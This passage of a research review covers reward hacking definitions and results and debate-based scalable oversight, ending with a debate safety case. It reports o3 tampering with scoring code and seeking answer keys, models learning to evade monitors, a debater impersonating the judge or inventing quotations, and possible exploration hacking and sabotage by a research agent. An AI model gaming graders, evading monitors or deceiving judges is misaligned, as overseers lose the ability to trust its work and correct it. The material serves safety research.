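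The definition meets both requirements by using a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy.

Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy spends 0.5 of the day in the attic, 0.3 in the bedroom and 0.2 charging, which has a true value of 1.3. The correlation between the proxy attic + bedroom and the true reward is then about 0.83. Spending the whole day in the bedroom maximises this proxy but lowers the true value to 1, so the proxy is hackable by the new definition too. The proxy 3 × attic + bedroom is not hackable by the new definition, because maximising it raises the true value to 2. The new definition therefore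 separates the harmful disagreement from the harmless one.

But whether the proxy is hackable depends on the base policy. If the robot had started by spending only 0.2 of its day in the attic and 0.3 in the bedroom, the base value would be 0.7. Every policy that maximises attic + bedroom has a true value of at least 1, so the same proxy would not be hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a similar test from the older definition by considering only two policies, the best one for the proxy and a reference policy.

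Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how the true return changes. Measure each change in return in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy, and let r be the correlation. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where χ² measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies are from those of the base policy. Two plans for the robot illustrate this, both of which raise the proxy from 0.8 to 1. If it shares its charging time between the rooms in proportion to the time it already spends there, χ² is 0.25. The formula guarantees that the true value rises by at least 0.21, and it actually rises by 0.325. If the robot moves to the bedroom for the whole day, χ² is 2.33 and the formula allows a loss of up to 0.33. The actual loss is 0.3.

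This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy's visit frequencies. Laidlaw and colleagues tried such penalties in four realistic settings and a small grid world. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and the trained cars blocked a motorway entrance so that traffic already on the motorway could go faster. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. In the grid world, a robot watered tomatoes but could also stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true return (higher is better), with the traffic and diabetes figures in thousands.

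| Setting | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone lowered the true return below the base policy's, so the definition includes all five. But earlier researchers had studied the traffic, pandemic and diabetes settings as examples of reward hacking, so the experiments don't test whether the definition also includes cases that aren't reward hacking. The penalty results are for the penalty strength that gave the best true return. A designer who can't measure the true reward would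 not know which strength to choose. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was itself a larger learned model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation.

### Goodhart's law as a curve

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a more specific pattern, in which increasing the optimisation pressure first raises the true return and then lowers it. They explain this geometrically. Suppose the proxy is attic + 1.2 × bedroom, and the robot starts with a third of its day in each room and a third on the charger, so the true value is 1. If training always takes the steepest route up the proxy, it first turns charging time into cleaning time, and the true value rises to about 1.45. Once no charging time remains, training can raise the proxy further only by moving time from the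 attic to the bedroom, which lowers the true value back to 1.

To see how common such drops are, they generated many small worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They sampled pairs of reward functions and used mixtures of the two as proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it. The true return dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. By the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, almost all of these pairs of true reward and proxy were hackable, so most hackable pairs did not produce a drop. The percentage depends on which worlds and rewards they sampled and is not an estimate for any real system.

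Karwowski and colleagues also give a rule for stopping training early, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward as vectors. Training stops when the proxy's gain, relative to the change in visit frequencies, falls below a threshold that depends on this angle. For the robot, the angle is about 39 degrees and the rule stops training at 1.45. The rule prevented every drop in true reward in their experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. For example, with the harmless proxy 3 × attic + bedroom, a designer who knew only that the angle was below 45 degrees would stop at a true value of 1.75, although further training would reach 2. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't drop.

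### What evaluators call cheating

According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), the formal literature treats the gap between proxy and true reward as a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent. People who test language models pay much more attention to what the model was trying to do.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, describes tests in which OpenAI's model o3 tampered with scoring code or found the answers used to check its work. METR counted hacks in 39 of 128 runs on one set of AI research tasks, where the model could see the whole scoring function, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set. To find the hacks, staff manually reviewed runs with suspiciously high scores in the first set and runs that another model flagged as suspicious in the second.

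METR counted runs as reward hacking even if they did not get a high score. When it examined every run on the three groups of tasks where high scores had revealed hacks, it found far more, because many attempted hacks had failed. METR also counted runs in which o3 searched for answers that the model wrongly believed were on the computer, although METR acknowledged that this might not be cheating. In another task, models often used prohibited operations and got very high scores. METR left that task out of its count because the models might have forgotten the instruction not to use those operations.

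Forgetfulness or misunderstanding is a poor explanation for many other runs. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. In METR's tests on one task, o3 planned to hack in 80% of 20 attempts, and adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. Other cases are less clear. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

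No formal definition of reward hacking picks out the same runs an evaluator would flag. Suppose a model solves 2 of 10 programming tasks before training. After training, it solves 5 honestly and tricks the grader on 3 more, so it scores 8. An evaluator would flag the three runs that tricked the grader. But if the true reward is the number of honest solutions, it has risen from 2 to 5, so this is not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition with the untrained model as the base policy. Whether it is an example of Goodhart's law depends on whether the model solved more tasks honestly at some earlier stage of training, and an evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell.

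Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, the score and the true reward are hackable, because a policy that solved 6 tasks honestly and never cheated would have a lower score and a higher true return than the trained model. They would be hackable even if the trained model had never cheated, so the definition doesn't tell an evaluator whether this model exploited the grader's weakness. The evaluator could instead compare individual runs, and count a run as a hack if it scores higher than an honest attempt but has less true value. This would identify successful exploits but miss failed ones. The evaluator would also first have to decide that tricking the grader has no true value, which is most of what METR's reviewers were deciding.

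The formal definitions also include behaviour that few people would call cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a reward model at OpenAI that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it learned to mention them, and further models trained on some of those answers became fixated on the creatures too. If users preferred answers without goblins, the proxy reward rose while the true reward fell, but no model broke a rule or deceived anyone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards like this one from environments with loopholes, but calls the boundary fuzzy. Perhaps "reward hacking" needs more than one explication, as Carnap thought "confirms" did, with one for bad proxies and another for models that knowingly exploit them.

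How an evaluation scores cheating can greatly change its result. METR (2026) defined cheating on its software tasks as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It then tried to estimate the length of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the model's cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

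Since evaluators' judgements identify cheating better than the formulas do, developers might want to train models on those judgements. METR (2025) has released MALT, a collection of hand-labelled transcripts, because it lacked reliable examples for testing its automated monitors. But a monitor's verdict becomes another proxy once developers reward a model for passing the monitor, and by the theorem that proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. METR cites experiments in which models under strong optimisation learned to evade the monitor instead of stopping the hacking. It suggests using monitors to find loopholes in the scoring code and then fixing the code, without penalising the model.

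## Debate, from complexity theory to human judges

Developers can reward an AI system for good work only if someone can tell good work from bad. That gets harder as systems take on tasks their overseers don't fully understand. Researchers call this the problem of *scalable oversight*. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge.

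In a debate, two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. The judge rewards whichever said the most true and useful things, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In one example, about where the judge should go on holiday, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can no longer change the judge's mind. The judge has to consider only the line of argument that the two sides pursue, not everything relevant to a holiday.

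The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, each system does best by telling the truth, and training the systems against each other should make them honest. Irving and colleagues considered it an empirical question whether the claim holds in any particular setting, but they also gave a theoretical reason to hope that it does.

### The theorem about PSPACE

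If a polynomial-time program replaces the human judge, it can answer the questions in the class *P* on its own. If an AI supplies evidence, the program can also confirm answers to questions in *NP*, such as whether a large number has a factor below some limit. Such a factor is easy to check, even though it may be hard to find. *PSPACE* is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who wins a game of Go of limited length if both sides play perfectly. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

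In a debate with two statements, Alice wins if there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge agrees with her. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every", and by a standard theorem, every question in PSPACE can be written in this form. So for any such question, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom the correct side wins a debate of polynomial length if both sides play optimally.

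For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are actually six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range, and since her two counts must add up to seven, at least one is false. Bob challenges a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
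|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up, sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had put the false prime somewhere else, Bob would have led the judge there. If she had given the true counts throughout, she would have won whichever ranges Bob challenged. The tree of possible debates ends in 16 numbers, but the judge checks only one. For the primes up to a billion, 30 rounds of halving are enough to reach a single number.

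### What the analogy replaces

Irving and colleagues described these complexity arguments as "analogies only". The theorem makes three substitutions:

- An exact checker, which applies the same rule every time, replaces human judgement.
- Optimal play replaces persuasion. Each side finds its best move however much calculation that takes.
- Formally defined questions, which have a correct answer whoever the judge is, replace open ones.

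The exact checker matters because a single mistake can reverse the outcome of a debate. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose the judge wrongly believes that 91 (7 × 13) is also prime. If Alice correctly says 25, Bob can direct the dispute to 91 and win. If she says 26 and counts 91 as prime, she wins. Skilled players seek out the mistake, so the judge rewards the wrong answer every time despite being right about 99 of the 100 numbers.

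On an open question such as where to go on holiday, two judges may rank Alaska and Bali differently even after hearing everything relevant, so winning the debate can't mean having found the one correct answer.

Debate also needs evidence that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if neither side can reveal the coin. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could select misleading pixels but not invent any, which makes this much easier than a debate in ordinary language.

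### Obfuscated arguments

Optimal play assumes that the honest side can always find the lie. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. Alice splits the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but finding out which could require factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he guesses, he has to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row.

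In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a false claim is supported by a long argument whose flaw neither debater can locate. Researchers ran into it in 2020 in debates between people. The judge can't just side with a debater who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that was correct.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having the debaters write out a complete argument that a person could check step by step. The honest side can then win with polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A person has to judge only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. For example, a judge might need to read only a few sentences of a very long contract.

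"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" models human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question in a single step. In one version of the theorem, which has also been checked with proof-verification software, the answers can be partly random. But the model defines the correct answer in terms of the oracle's judgements, so it can't represent a judge who is consistently wrong. If the oracle answered that 91 is prime, the model would count 91 as prime, even though 91 is 7 × 13.

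The method also requires an argument short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer by a short calculation even when the version a human could check is far too long to produce. The debaters then have to explore one path through an unwritten argument, which makes obfuscation possible again.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process with that part, and human judgement settles the last round. Alice gains from Bob's errors only if she gets their direction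 right, and she gains more from larger errors.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Because Alice can't find the false part, the one she picks is probably true. Bob's estimate is then off by only 0.1, or by about 0.01 if she hides the flaw in the same way again, so she gains almost nothing by hiding it.

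But Bob can use the same doubts against a correct argument, so the theorem assumes *stability*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each part has at most probability p of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × p of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all of 100 steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step could add up to certainty that one of them fails. If the claim is instead that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do, 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is only 40/10 = 4.

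The theorem also assumes *provability*, meaning that Alice can correctly answer every question raised by her way of splitting the claim. If both assumptions hold often enough, Alice answers almost every question correctly in any equilibrium of the game. To guarantee 95% accuracy with ρ = 4, each assumption can fail on only about one question in 6,400 at a depth of two, and about one in 410,000 at a depth of five. The bound on Bob's computing power also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each split. For the 60 studies this factor would be 2¹⁸⁰, so the guarantee is practical only when each split has few parts.

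If an argument is unstable, Alice can lose even when she is right. Bob can still defeat her false arguments, so instability makes the method less useful without making it unsafe. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision uses the unconditional probability that each part is wrong.

Researchers are still changing the rules of debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient protocols with only one AI system.

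### Experiments with nothing hidden from the judge

In several experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges answered questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Human and model judges did better after a debate than after a *consultancy*, in which one consultant argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in the human consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured relevant evidence.

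The advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal take this as a sign that some of the benefit had come from finding evidence rather than from better checking (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tested weaker models judging stronger ones on subjects such as mathematics and coding. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Tests of this kind are closer to the theorem, in which the judge can see the whole question but lacks the computing power to answer it.

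Elasky and colleagues ran a similar test with five pairs of models, using 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution and also played a critic that could agree or disagree with it, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. The score is out of 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

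The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, although in the theorem, debate needs many rounds to reach all of PSPACE.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the collaborative format, while two stronger judges did about 3% better with debate. The result for the weakest judges is a concern for debate, which is meant for judges much weaker than the systems they oversee.

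### Training models to win debates

Most of these experiments used models not trained to win debates, so the models may have debated far from optimally. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play both Alice, who solved maths problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

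In a comparison run without Bob, Alice learned to insert text impersonating the judge, and by 60% of the way through training she did so in almost every solution. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between that result and the run without Bob.

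This success depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticisms, to at most 150 words in the longest version tested. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote at length and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

With a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often believed him. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the liar speaks last to a weak judge. Giving Alice a rebuttal restored her accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge. The extra round helped, as the theory suggests, although Bob kept bluffing and Alice answered him with capital letters and accusations.

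### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again.

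Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not improve after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). People who dropped their first opinion and guessed would have scored 50%, so accuracy after debate was only slightly better than chance. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges varied widely. Without any instruction about what to believe beforehand, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance, and a small model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Developers who replace human judges with models to save money therefore can't assume that debate will help humans and models equally.

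*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberate rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage with human judges. It includes only debates in which the trick had already swayed a model judge. This selection helps find weaknesses, but it can't show how often they would affect ordinary debates.

### A safety case with visible gaps

A *safety case* sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should believe that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate and runs it in an offline data centre. The argument has four main claims:

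1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. Errors this rare cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Nobody can check the second claim by marking all the agent's answers, since the reason for using debate is that people can't do this reliably. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine a process that explores every argument and counterargument and puts each line of debate to a simulated human judge. It would be far too expensive to run. They then argue that debate gives nearly the same answers as this full process, and that those answers are mostly true. The main steps have different kinds of support:

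| Step | Proposed support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Players with realistic computing power can play almost optimally | Proof about the debate rules | Theorem, given its assumptions |
| Further training brings little improvement | Training results | Empirical |
| The players have reached near-optimal play, not a worse stopping point | Evidence that they explored the best strategies | Unproven |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as the full process | Proof about the debate rules | Theorem, given its assumptions |
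| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates | Empirical |
| Small errors do not change the conclusion | None yet | Unproven |
| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training and checks on it | Empirical |
| Rare errors cannot add up to sabotage | Analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation | Empirical |

The third step could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. One test they suggest is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking.

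They also give reasons to doubt that the full process would always find the truth. An experienced researcher may know from many examples that a project will fail, but be unable to prove it step by step. A false argument might also use a word in different senses on different branches, and a judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice. The figures from Carro and colleagues for human judges are also discouraging, although the participants were not experts and the debates were short.

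The fourth claim needs more than a low average error rate. Suppose sabotage takes 20 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%. That averages one bad action per run, but an agent that took 20 bad actions in one run out of every 20, and none in the others, would have the same average. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre between runs and keep retraining the agent to make such coordination harder, but acknowledge that it might still happen. They also define honesty as giving correct answers, so a paper that misled its readers without making a false statement could count as honest.

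Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. But because they list stability as a separate step, readers can see that the later correction to its definition affects that step and the proofs that rely on it, but not the evidence about human judges or the analysis of sabotage.
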